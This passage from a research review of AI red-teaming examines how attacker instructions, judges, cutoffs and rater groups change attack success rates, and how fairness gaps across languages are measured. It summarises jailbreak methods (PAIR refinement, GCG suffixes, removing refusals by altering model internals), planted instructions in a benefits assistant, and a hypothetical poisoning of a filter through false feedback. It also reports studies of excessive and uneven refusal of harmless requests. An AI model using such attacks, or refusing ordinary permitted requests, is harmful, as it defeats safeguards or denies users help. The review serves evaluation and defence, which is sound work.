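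The same attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each set. It then refined them with PAIR, a method in which the attacker rewrites a prompt using the target's replies. The five targets were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave a usable result.

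| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity of the harm | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The averages for specificity combine patterns that differ by type of harm. For physical harm and autonomy, the rate fell as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it dropped from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent and then rose to 22.7. One of the sharpest falls was on GLM-5.2, the largest target, from 13.9 per cent for physical harm in general to about 5 per cent when the instructions named loss of life. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to the model's strong defences against well-known dangers, which vaguer prompts get past. If they are right, a team that tests only for the most serious harm it can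 name may report a low rate and miss easier ways to cause other harms.

However, the levels differ in subject as well as detail. The middle level for autonomy is breach of copyright, and the most specific level is a request for a long passage from one particular novel. Because each kind of harm has only one specific example, the experiment can't separate the effect of being specific from the effect of choosing that example.

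Instruction length had the strongest statistical association with success. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows, while long instructions give it material for a persuasive pretext. Medium-length instructions may restrict it without helping. This is a plausible guess, but they made it after seeing the results.

The evidence on length, examples and definitions is also weaker because the experimenters chose only the harm and the level of detail, and recorded these three features from the finished instructions. Examples appear only in the Anthropic and AISI templates, and definitions only in the Meta and AISI templates. Each of these comparisons is therefore between two templates and three others, so any other difference between the templates could explain the result, even with many thousands of attacks. Feffer and colleagues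 acknowledge this problem.

Instructions also changed the content of the attacks. For self-harm, one prompt based on Gray Swan's wording cast the target as a forum moderator looking for members at risk, while one based on Anthropic's wording cast it as a therapist with a distressed client. Before refinement, some prompts were hardly attacks at all. One asked for an explanation of climate change, and another, meant to provoke a breach of copyright, asked for the first page of the US Constitution, which is in the public domain. Readers therefore can't tell from a low success rate alone whether the system was robust or the attacker misunderstood the task.

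### How much the wording matters

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target. In their statistical model, a typical change of target multiplies the odds of success by 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies them by 1.24. These changes would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 21 and 20 per cent respectively.

The near-equality holds only for those five targets, which were about equally easy to attack. When the experimenters added a proprietary frontier model, whose name they withhold until publication, the multiplier for variation between targets rose from 1.31 to about 5.7. With that model included, the choice of target matters far more than the wording, although the wording can still decide a close comparison.

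When the frontier model was the only target, specificity, examples and definitions still predicted success, though specificity and examples did so only narrowly. Length, the strongest predictor in the main experiment, did not predict success (*p* = 0.33).

Feffer and colleagues then used the frontier model as the attacker. Success rates rose overall, and specificity and length mattered again. Examples and definitions reached statistical significance only after the researchers removed the term that accounted for other differences between the five templates. They present this as a way around the term's statistical overlap with these features, since each template either has examples or doesn't. But without that term, the estimated effects of examples and definitions include the effects of the other differences between templates. The replication supports an effect of specificity, gives mixed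 support for an effect of length, and leaves the effects of examples and definitions unsettled.

The study had no human testers, so it can't show whether people respond to the wording as a model does. It also relied on one judge, and a different judge could have produced different rates.

### Eight judges, one set of answers

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the judge by keeping the responses fixed and changing only the scoring. The study collected 2,080 responses by sending the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench to two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under each of two attacks. One attack, GCG, adds a string of characters found by automated search. The other alters the model's internal workings so that it rarely refuses.

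The judges came from published red-teaming papers. The simplest, refusal matching, counted a response as a success unless it contained one of 37 phrases such as "I cannot". Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI's Moderation tool were classifiers. The other four judges were GPT-4o with different prompts, two of which stated criteria for harm. The first author also labelled all 1,040 GCG responses by hand, without seeing the judges' labels.

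The table gives the results for GCG. Kappa measures how far agreement with the human labels exceeds chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The last two columns count errors relative to the human labels, which include 48 successes.

| Judge | Llama-2 rate | Llama-3 rate | Kappa | Missed successes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
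| Refusal matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
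| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

Because successes were so rare, the percentage of matching verdicts is a poor test of a judge. OpenAI's tool agreed with the annotator on 92 per cent of responses, but a judge that marked every response as a failure would have agreed on 95 per cent. The overall success rate is also a poor test. The version of GPT-4o with a 1–5 scale wrongly flagged 16 responses as successes, a third of all those it flagged. It also missed 16 real successes, so its overall rate across both models still matched the human figure of 4.6 per cent.

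The success rate from the same 1–5 scores depends heavily on the cutoff. Counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6 per cent. Counting only the top score, as some published papers do, gave 1.3 per cent and lowered kappa from 0.65 to 0.31. Changing the cutoff hardly affected the judge with the 0–10 scale, whose rate stayed between 5.6 and 6.2 per cent because most of its scores were near one end or the other.

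Two of the judges disagreed about which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier gave GCG a higher success rate on Llama-2 (4.4 per cent, against 1.9 on Llama-3), while OpenAI's tool gave it a higher rate on Llama-3 (7.7 per cent, against 3.5 on Llama-2). The annotator found little difference between the models. Only the OpenAI result remains significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so a researcher who relied on that tool alone would still have been misled after running a significance test.

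Wan and colleagues traced both gaps to particular kinds of response. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama-3, and 14 of the 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's tool raised 34 false alarms on Llama-3. Of these, 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool scored each response without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

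Those false alarms are plain mistakes, but other disagreements come from different definitions of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's tool flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one version of GPT-4o treated it as parody. More accurate software wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because someone has to decide whether parody counts as harmful.

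Large differences remained whichever judge was used. The attack on the models' internals beat GCG by at least 58 percentage points under all eight judges. The choice of judge is most likely to mislead when two rates are close, as they often are when a developer compares successive versions of a model.

### Criteria that researchers inherit

Researchers seldom make the choice explicit. In a review of 76 academic papers on red teaming, Wan and colleagues found that 66 reported an attack success rate but only 5 developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judging model, and 23 gave none. Some papers combined approaches. The review covers major conferences up to June 2025 and leaves out most industry reports, so it is not evidence of what developers disclose.

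All the requests in the experiment were in English and came from one list. The two target models date from 2023 and 2024, and the GPT-4o judges are well behind the current generation. The researchers ran GCG with less computing power than its inventors used. The rates are not a guide to the safety of current systems.

The human labels are also one person's judgement, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth. An annotator from another group might label the same examples differently. Annotators also need enough knowledge to apply even a written criterion. A programmer can tell whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

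### "Did not refuse" and "could plausibly cause harm"

The 1,040 GCG responses were scored by two criteria. Refusal matching checks only whether the model refused. The annotator judged whether the response was a harmful completion of the request, using a standard that depended on the stakes. For requests about weapons or hacking, agreeing and giving steps was enough, even if the steps wouldn't work. For less serious requests, such as fake news, the content had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count.

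| Criterion | Llama-2 successes | Llama-3 successes | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not refuse | 35 of 520 | 33 of 520 | 6.5% |
| Harmful completion, including plausible harm for less serious requests | 22 of 520 | 26 of 520 | 4.6% |

The looser criterion raises the combined rate by about two fifths. Llama-2 looks slightly weaker than Llama-3 under that criterion and slightly stronger under the stricter one, but neither difference is large enough to mean much.

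The two sets of counted responses differ by more than the totals suggest. Refusal matching counted 27 responses that the annotator rejected. A model can avoid every phrase on the list and still do nothing harmful. In one response that the annotator marked as a failure, the model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for sauce. Refusal matching also missed 7 responses that the annotator counted. Each must have contained a listed phrase, which can easily happen by accident in a harmful answer because the list includes "never" and "is not".

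The right criterion depends on the threat model. For the benefits assistant, "did not refuse" would be useless against planted instructions. An assistant that ignores the hidden text and summarises the letter as usual has not refused anything, so its safe response would be scored as a successful attack. But for a request that a system should always decline, failure to refuse may be exactly what the team wants to count.

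### Two judges on recent models

The problem persists with better judges. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents, which are assistants that use tools such as email and calendars for a user. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same recorded runs, which covered 250 scenarios for each of four models. A judge counted a scenario only if it found that a harmful outcome had occurred, that the condition behind it was plausible, and that the user had asked for nothing harmful.

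| Model tested | Both judges | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Opus 5 as judge | Either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 39.6% | 52.8% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 23.6% | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 22.4% | 28.8% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 19.6% | 16.4% | 28.4% |

The four models rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them vary. GPT-5.6 Sol scores about 30 points worse than Claude Opus 4.8 when Opus 5 is the judge, and 4 points worse when GPT-5.6 Sol is the judge. For Claude Opus 4.8, at least one judge found harm in 71 scenarios, but both judges found it in only 19 of them.

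The rate was higher with Opus 5 as judge for every model except the one from its own company, and the gap between the judges was widest when GPT-5.6 Sol judged itself. Favouritism would produce this pattern, but four models are too few to establish it, and each figure comes from a single run. The experiment measured how much the rates depend on the judge, not which judge was right. For their main results, Jung and colleagues counted only the scenarios on which both judges agreed. This excludes many false alarms, but also any real harm that one judge missed.

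### The minimum a report should disclose

These results justify a short list of disclosures that readers need to interpret an attack success rate or compare it with another. The list should include the number of tries because, as shown in the formal analysis, a best-of-50 rate and a one-try rate measure different things. An auditor can check every item using a sample of stored responses if the run records include failures as well as successes.

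| What to disclose | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|
| The instructions given to testers or to the attacker model | Read a sample of attempts to see whether they pursue the stated harms; run a small new batch from the same instructions and score it in the same way |
| The harm criterion, including whether compliance alone is enough | Ask two people to apply it separately to the same responses, and see how often they disagree |
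| The judge, its version and prompt, and its errors on a human-labelled sample | Run the judge again on stored responses to see whether its verdicts recur; rescore a sample by hand to count misses and false alarms |
| The cutoff between failure and success | Recalculate the rate from the raw scores at neighbouring cutoffs |
| The number of tries per request, and the rule for combining them | Count the tries in the run records; rescore one response per request, chosen at random, to get a one-try rate |
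| The model version and settings, including filters and tools | Send a sample of requests to the same version again, and score the old and new responses together |

In the X-AgentRed experiment, three of the models had access to all 914 simulated tools, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's interface accepted at most 256. Jung and colleagues report this limit, so readers can allow for it when they compare the models.

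A team that withholds its exact instructions to prevent misuse can describe them along the thirteen dimensions instead, as Feffer and colleagues suggest. An auditor bound by confidentiality could still read the full instructions.

The auditor needs to choose the sample carefully when checking the judge by hand. Suppose the agency's red team makes 2,000 attempts to plant instructions in the benefits assistant, and the judge counts 30 successes (1.5 per cent). A random sample of 100 responses would probably contain only one or two successes, too few to test the judge. The auditor should instead rescore all 30 flagged responses and a random 300 of the 1,970 that the judge rejected.

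If the auditor confirms 24 of the 30 and finds 2 successes among the 300, the judge has probably missed about 2 × 1,970/300, or 13, in all. The corrected total is 37, a rate of about 1.9 per cent. But this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two misses. At 95 per cent confidence, the judge may have missed between 2 and 47 successes, so the corrected rate could be between 1.3 and 3.6 per cent. Rescoring more of the rejected responses would narrow this range.

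Wan and colleagues also recommend stating the annotators' relevant expertise and using more than one judge when comparing models or attacks. For the benefits assistant, the person who rescores the sample has to know benefits law and read the language of the response. The agency would need a separate check in each of the four languages, since a judge that makes few mistakes in English may make many in Somali.

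## Comparisons between groups: whose harms are tested and who judges them

A red team can score every response correctly and still be unfair to some of the system's users. It may never test for the harms that one group faces, or it may let outsiders decide what counts as an insult to that group. Four questions distinguish these problems, and each needs its own measure because a system can do well on one and badly on another.

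| Question | Measure | Example from the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Whose harms does the threat model include? | Coverage: entries and attempts for each group, split by severity | Whether any entry concerns Somali speakers losing payments |
| Does the system fail some groups more? | Group gap, and worst-group rate (the failure rate for the group that fares worst) | Wrong deadlines in each of the four languages |
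| Do its safeguards burden some groups more? | Gap in false refusals, by language, dialect or identity terms | 19 per cent in Somali, 3 per cent in English |
| Whose judgement defines harm? | Disagreement between raters inside and outside the affected group | Whether Somali claimants and agency staff agree that a reply is insulting |

Coverage has to account for severity as well as the number of tests. A team that makes 500 attempts to get rude replies in Somali but none to get a wrong deadline has not tested for the failure that costs people money.

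### Whose harms enter the threat model

Testers who choose their own targets drift towards familiar harms and attacks that easily succeed. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this at Google DeepMind by generating separate instructions for each conversation. Software filled in a template with the rule to break, how aggressive to be and what kind of user to imitate, while testers chose the topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, drawn from four racial labels, three gender labels and combinations such as Black women. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with one proprietary model, averaging 16 turns each.

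The instructions strongly affected what people tested. Weidinger and colleagues took samples of just under 4,000 conversations from STAR and from two earlier exercises, and sorted them into 20 themes. The three themes that dealt with racial and gender bias, racism, and hatred of demographic groups together made up 51 per cent of the STAR sample, 15 per cent of the sample from an exercise Anthropic published in 2022, and 7 per cent of the sample from a public contest at the DEF CON security conference in 2023.

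That is expected, since only the STAR testers were told to attack particular groups. It doesn't show that STAR had broader coverage overall. None of the three exercises closely matched the conversations that real users had flagged as bad, where the largest theme, at about 30 per cent, was advice and recommendations. Generated instructions spread attempts evenly over a list, but someone has to write that list, and STAR's had no entries for religion, disability or age.

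People can recognise harms from their own lives that a developer would not think to put on a checklist. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states, where 524 people looked for harmful outputs from image generators. Some participants in Nigeria objected to a picture of a cat's eye, which a model had produced from a prompt in Nigerian Pidgin, because they associate cats with witchcraft. A tester with a checklist of violence, sex and hate would have passed the picture. The organisers had encouraged prompts based on local metaphors and symbols, so the number of such prompts partly reflects that request, but the examples still involve harms that the checklist omits.

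Existing test sets are an unreliable substitute for this work. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports an audit of about 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. When the auditors examined the portion in a single language, they often found that claims of multilingual coverage were unsupported. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) assembled 400 harmful requests relevant to Nigeria. They could adapt only 172 from four standard English datasets and wrote the other 228 themselves, including requests for the kind of election falsehoods that spread on WhatsApp.

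### Attacks aimed at one group

Some attackers want to harm a particular group, most simply by using a system to mass-produce abuse or lies about it. Safeguards may not protect all groups equally. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused toxic requests about some groups more often than others, and complied more often when the target was a dominant group. An attacker who doesn't care which group to abuse can pick the least protected one, so a threat model for this kind of attack needs a success rate for each target group.

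An attacker can also try to make the system serve a group badly. Suppose people hostile to Somali immigrants flood the benefits agency's feedback form with false reports that harmless questions in Somali are attempted fraud. The agency retrains its filter on the reports, and the false refusal rate in Somali rises from 3 to 23 per cent. If Somali speakers ask 5 per cent of all questions and nothing else changes, the overall rate rises only from 3 to 4 per cent, too little to suggest an attack.

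To simulate this, the red team could send the false reports to an isolated copy of the system and measure the false refusal rate in each language before and after. It would then subtract the average change in the other languages from the change in Somali, because retraining might make the filter stricter for everyone, which would be a different problem. The harm criterion for the entry would be a limit on the remaining difference.

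### Whether the system fails some groups more

STAR found no statistically significant difference between races, or between genders, in how likely the target model was to produce hate speech or stereotypes about them. But when Weidinger and colleagues added combinations of race and gender to their statistical model, it fitted the results significantly better (*p* = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes). The target model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, a difference that comparing races and genders separately would have missed. The findings about which combinations fared worst come from exploratory tests, so they need repeating.

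An extra complication in comparing languages is that a model may give a harmless response only because it did not understand the request. Anyanwu and colleagues put their 400 requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers of each language judged a sample of the responses for harm and, separately, for whether the model had understood the request.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Harmful, Pidgin | Understood, Yoruba |
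|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% |

Qwen3 in Yoruba had the lowest rate of harmful answers in the table, but this doesn't show that it is safe, because it understood only about one request in twelve. Llama 3.1 8B often just repeated the request. Gemini 2.0 Flash is the only model that both understood Yoruba well and rarely gave harmful answers. GPT-4o mini failed in the opposite way, refusing 47 per cent of the requests in English but only 1 per cent in Yoruba.

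These models are all well behind the current generation, and the comprehension scores aren't entirely reliable. The raters judged that GPT-4o mini understood only 50 per cent of the English requests, which is hard to believe. They may have marked some refusals as failures to understand. Still, the study gives a strong reason to report a measure of comprehension alongside any low attack success rate in a language.

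Recent models aren't always less safe outside English. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with 1,235 harmful requests about national security and public safety. Professional translators put every request into Korean. For 670 of them, the translators also replaced American institutions and places with Korean ones, which let the researchers separate the effects of language and setting. On a severity-weighted scale from 0 to 100, responses were on average 10 points less harmful in Korean than in English. Moving the scenario to Korea lowered the score by another 4 points.

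The attacks were not equally good in both languages, so the results do not show that Korean speakers face less risk. Expert testers had refined the attacks against American models, and translation may have made their tricks less effective. Lee and colleagues therefore removed the tricks and gave the models the bare requests. The average difference in compliance between the languages shrank to 0.9 percentage points, but its direction differed between proprietary and open models. Five proprietary models complied less in Korean, by an average of 4.5 points, while five open models complied more, by 6 points. A fair comparison of two languages therefore requires equal effort from attackers in each, as well as the same list of requests.

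### How many trials a comparison needs

A group gap can easily be an accident of small numbers. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates in two groups and *p̄* is their average, the number of trials needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which limits the chance of reporting a gap when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 5 and 10 per cent, the numerator is (0.730 + 0.312)², or about 1.086. Dividing by 0.05² gives 434.4, so the team needs 435 trials per group.

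| True rates in the two groups | Trials per group |
|---|---|
| 3% and 19% | 59 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 3% and 6% | 749 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |

In the last three rows, one group fares twice as badly as the other, but the sample needed to detect the difference grows more than fivefold as the harm becomes rarer. This is a problem because the gravest harms tend to be rare. With 200 questions in each language, the benefits agency would easily detect the Somali gap of 3 against 19 per cent. It would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 3 to about 10 per cent, and would probably miss a doubling to 6 per cent.

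Anyanwu and colleagues had about 120 judged responses for each model in each language. GPT-4o mini's increase from 18 to 41 per cent is much too large to attribute to chance. Llama 3.1 8B's increase from 34 per cent in English to 46 per cent in Pidgin is just short of statistical significance if the two sets of responses are treated as independent. Both sets answer translations of the same requests, so a paired analysis might be more sensitive, but any correlation between related requests increases the number of responses needed.

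The worst-group rate can be high by chance alone. If ten groups all have a true failure rate of 5 per cent and a team runs 100 trials in each, the chance that at least one group shows 9 per cent or more is nearly a half. A team should therefore retest the worst group with new questions before publishing its rate. Weidinger and colleagues restricted the combinations of race and gender in STAR to keep enough conversations in each, and any team with a fixed budget faces the same choice between more groups and more trials per group.

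### Safeguards that burden some groups more

Raw refusal rates can suggest discrimination where there is none. Suppose a filter refuses 90 per cent of toxic requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones, whoever they mention. If 80 per cent of the test prompts about one religion are toxic and 20 per cent of those about another, the refusal rates will be 73 and 22 per cent, although the filter treats both religions identically. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) adjusts for such differences in toxicity and reports largest gaps of 1.2 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.2 for Teuken, another language model. Identity words could still trigger refusals of harmless prompts, which makes it harder for people to discuss their own communities.

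A user's stated identity can matter more than their use of a dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean male sales executive. In others, the instruction contained features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. A control version used standard English and gave no identity.

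One of the two models never refused. The other, Gemma-3-12B, failed to complete the task 1,743 times, and its failure rate was 7.5 percentage points higher when the prompt said the user was Black than when it said the user was White. Those two prompts differed by a single word, so the comparison isolates the effect of stated race. Dialect didn't have the same effect, as the AAVE version produced 116 evasive replies, compared with 95 for the control and 630 for the stated Black user.

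Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" and attribute the failures to safety filters, but their own data make that doubtful. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were explicit policy refusals, and the rest were evasions such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. An unfinished sentence from an encyclopaedia also contains little for a filter to block. The failures burden users whatever the cause, but loosening the safety filter might not remove that burden. The researchers also wrote the dialect prompts themselves, with one wording for each dialect, so the results may not hold for people who actually speak those dialects.

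*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found a smaller difference in the other direction. LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 42 per cent of prompts in AAVE and 39 per cent in standard English, while two other models refused almost none. Many of those refusals may have been reasonable, since the model typically cited rules against profiling or judging individuals. A difference in refusal rates shows a difference in false refusals only if the system should have answered the requests.

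When languages are compared, counting only refusals can miss most of the burden on users. *TukaBench* (2026) tested models on harmless prompts in English and six African languages. The models refused many of the prompts, often close to half, with no clear difference between English and the African languages, but they gave off-target or incoherent answers more often in the African languages. Because an irrelevant answer helps a claimant no more than a refusal does, the agency should measure the share of harmless questions that receive no usable answer. It should also report refusals and irrelevant replies separately, because they need different fixes.

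Lee and colleagues found that some models refused up to about twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English, so part of Korean speakers' apparent protection came from a general reluctance to answer. A low rate of false refusals isn't necessarily a good sign either. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to rewrite hateful text without the hate wrongly refused much more often in Spanish than in Chinese. It attributes the low Chinese rate to the models being less sensitive to toxic content in Chinese.

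All these rates also depend on how the tester phrases the request. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models tended to refuse more often when the prompt didn't insist on an answer. With such prompts, Llama 2 13B refused 74 per cent of requests to judge whether a text was offensive. On a logical inference task, the wording made little difference. A team should use several phrasings in every language, because a gap that appears with only one phrasing may be due to that phrasing.

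### Who decides what is harmful

STAR also tested whether ratings depend on who gives them. For conversations about hate speech or stereotypes, the organisers normally chose two raters from the group under attack. If their ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, an arbitrator from the same group read their reasons and gave a third rating. For comparison, the organisers gave some conversations to raters from outside the group.

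Raters from the group found a violation in 45 per cent of cases and outsiders in 39 per cent (*p* = 0.01). The paper's main text gives 30 per cent for outsiders, but its tables give 38 or 39. Hate speech accounts for most of the difference, with figures of 50 per cent for raters from the group and 41 for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 17 per cent of the conversations had both kinds of rater, so the two sets of raters mostly judged different conversations.

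The two kinds of rater also seemed to notice different things. People in the group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model let a user's prejudiced remark pass. Testers' success did not differ significantly by whether they belonged to the group they were targeting. They got the model to break the assigned rule in 26 per cent of attempts against their own group and 29 per cent against others. This suggests that if a team can recruit people from an affected group for only one job, they should be judges. The STAR participants all lived in the United States and worked in English, so the result may not carry over to Somali claimants in another country.

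*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a later study, used many more raters per item. It recruited 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 pairs, each a prompt and the image generated from it. If you pick one woman and one man at random, the chance that the woman gives the higher harm score is 55 per cent, where 50 would mean no difference. The chance that a Black rater gives a higher score than a White rater is 57 per cent. Age made almost no difference by itself. Both gaps narrowed when the raters estimated how harmful other people would find the image.

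These differences are modest, and they are probably smaller on ordinary material, because the researchers selected images that earlier raters had disagreed about. They can still change a panel's verdict. The researchers simulated panels of five and counted the images that one ethnic group would probably flag and everyone else would probably pass. Among 450 images tagged as biased, Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged between 24 and 28 such images, or about one in eighteen. A team that recruited only from the majority would miss these images.

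Raters trained in a company's safety policy also missed many of the bias cases that the diverse raters flagged, as did two automated classifiers. Nobody recorded the trained raters' backgrounds, so the difference may come from their training rather than their backgrounds. Asking a language model to imitate each group was no substitute for asking its members. The model was small, and its ratings correlated only weakly with theirs, with a rank correlation of about 0.23, compared with 0.02 when the model wasn't told the group.

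Some disagreement between raters comes from how a request is worded rather than from their views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found cases in which two wordings of the same dangerous request received harm ratings 100 points apart. Raters who respond to wording like this have no settled opinion for a fairness audit to take into account. A team can check for this by giving raters some items twice in different words. If group members' two ratings of the same item differ as much as their ratings differ from those of other groups, the gap between the groups is little evidence that they hold different views.

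Lee and colleagues found that automated judges can do worse in a second language. They compared panels of three model judges with human labels using F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge. The panel that did best on the original English material scored 0.88 on it but 0.75 on the versions in Korean with Korean settings. They chose a different panel that performed more evenly. With the first panel, the judges would have caused part of any measured gap between the languages.

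Practitioners have little guidance on choosing human raters. Eight of those interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* used some human evaluation, and each decided for themselves whom to ask because there was no agreed standard. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist for evaluators, which covers whether they used human raters in every language and whether they recorded how they chose them, including language skills, expertise, pay and conflicts of interest.

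A team should also report the rule it used to combine the ratings. If one rater in five is Somali and only that rater recognises an insult, a majority vote records no harm. Publishing separate verdicts from raters inside and outside the targeted group at least lets readers see what the vote removed. A team cannot use agreement statistics to choose which verdict should decide a release, because that is a question of legitimacy. Weidinger and colleagues give priority to the people under attack, arguing that they know the abuse best and are harmed by it.

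### Public exercises

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON could attack language models from eight developers in 50-minute sessions. More than 2,200 people took part, according to Friedler, Singh and colleagues in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society. The organisers set 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number or getting a model to call one group of people less valuable than another. Each challenge received over 1,000 submissions. The credit card challenge received over 2,000, of which more than 1,000 succeeded. Judges accepted about half of the submissions across all challenges.

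That half is not a failure rate, because people who queue at a security conference are not typical users, and they chose which challenges to try and which attempts to submit. Someone who fails 19 times and submits only the successful twentieth attempt has a success rate of 100 per cent among submissions but 5 per cent among attempts.

The later PLACES exercise recruited participants through universities in Cape Coast, Kano, Mangalore and Phagwara rather than at a conference. They attended workshops on AI safety and received money or other rewards. In Punjab, the organisers had budgeted for a counsellor, and about 39 per cent of the students used one. Participants submitted 26,139 harmful images with the prompts that produced them. Rastogi and colleagues compared this with an open online contest, in which 104 people submitted 3,025.

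PLACES was better at finding local harms, but its totals are no better for estimating rates of harm. The 81 participants in Ghana submitted 6,565 images, or 81 each on average, while the 183 in Nigeria submitted 5,152, or 28 each. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that image generators are worse for Ghanaians, because the universities recruited and paid people differently, and nobody knows how many harmless images the participants saw and ignored. Every submission can be considered for the threat model, but to compare groups, a team would have to turn the submitted failures into fixed tests and run the same number for each group.

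*Lost in Localization* (2025) describes such a test, which researchers in Singapore built starting with unsafe material from the local web. It has over 5,000 examples in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and thirteen safety filters performed significantly worse on it. Language models generated and labelled much of the set under human supervision, so it lacks the unexpected examples that a public exercise produces. But the researchers tested every filter on the same examples, and the results don't depend on who took part.

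### Can a red team test fairness at all?

Friedler and colleagues think red teaming is the wrong tool for much of this. They argue that it works when everyone can agree that a tester has found a flaw, such as a leaked credit card number. People disagree about what fairness means, so they can also disagree about whether an output that a tester calls unfair is a flaw. The researchers would rely more on impact assessments, external audits and public consultation.

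The objection is right that no red team can answer the question "is the assistant fair to Somali speakers?" But the agency can get a yes-or-no answer if it asks whether the assistant declines harmless questions in Somali at a rate more than 5 percentage points above its rate in English, as judged by Somali-speaking benefits advisers. Because the agency has written this criterion down, critics can argue that 5 points is too generous or that refusals are the wrong thing to count. DEF CON's organisers similarly specified that "valuable" could mean general importance, deserving human rights or moral worth.

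Raters can still disagree about how to apply a written criterion. STAR's raters had rules but disagreed about whether a story containing stereotypes promotes them, and their agreement was 0.50 on a scale like kappa's. If a report gives this figure and the verdicts of each group of raters, readers can see how much of the result depends on the definition. The dispute over definitions hardly matters for a finding of a large gap if both insiders and outsiders find it, but if only one side does, the people deciding on a release need to know about the disagreement.

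The objection is still partly right, because red teamers see only the system's responses and some unfairness happens afterwards. A Somali speaker who is refused by the assistant may give up on the claim, while an English speaker who gets the same refusal may phone the office and get an answer. Refusal rates could be identical in both languages even though the consequences are quite different. The agency would have to follow up with claimants to find this out.

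## Studies of testers: distress, skill and pressure inside organisations

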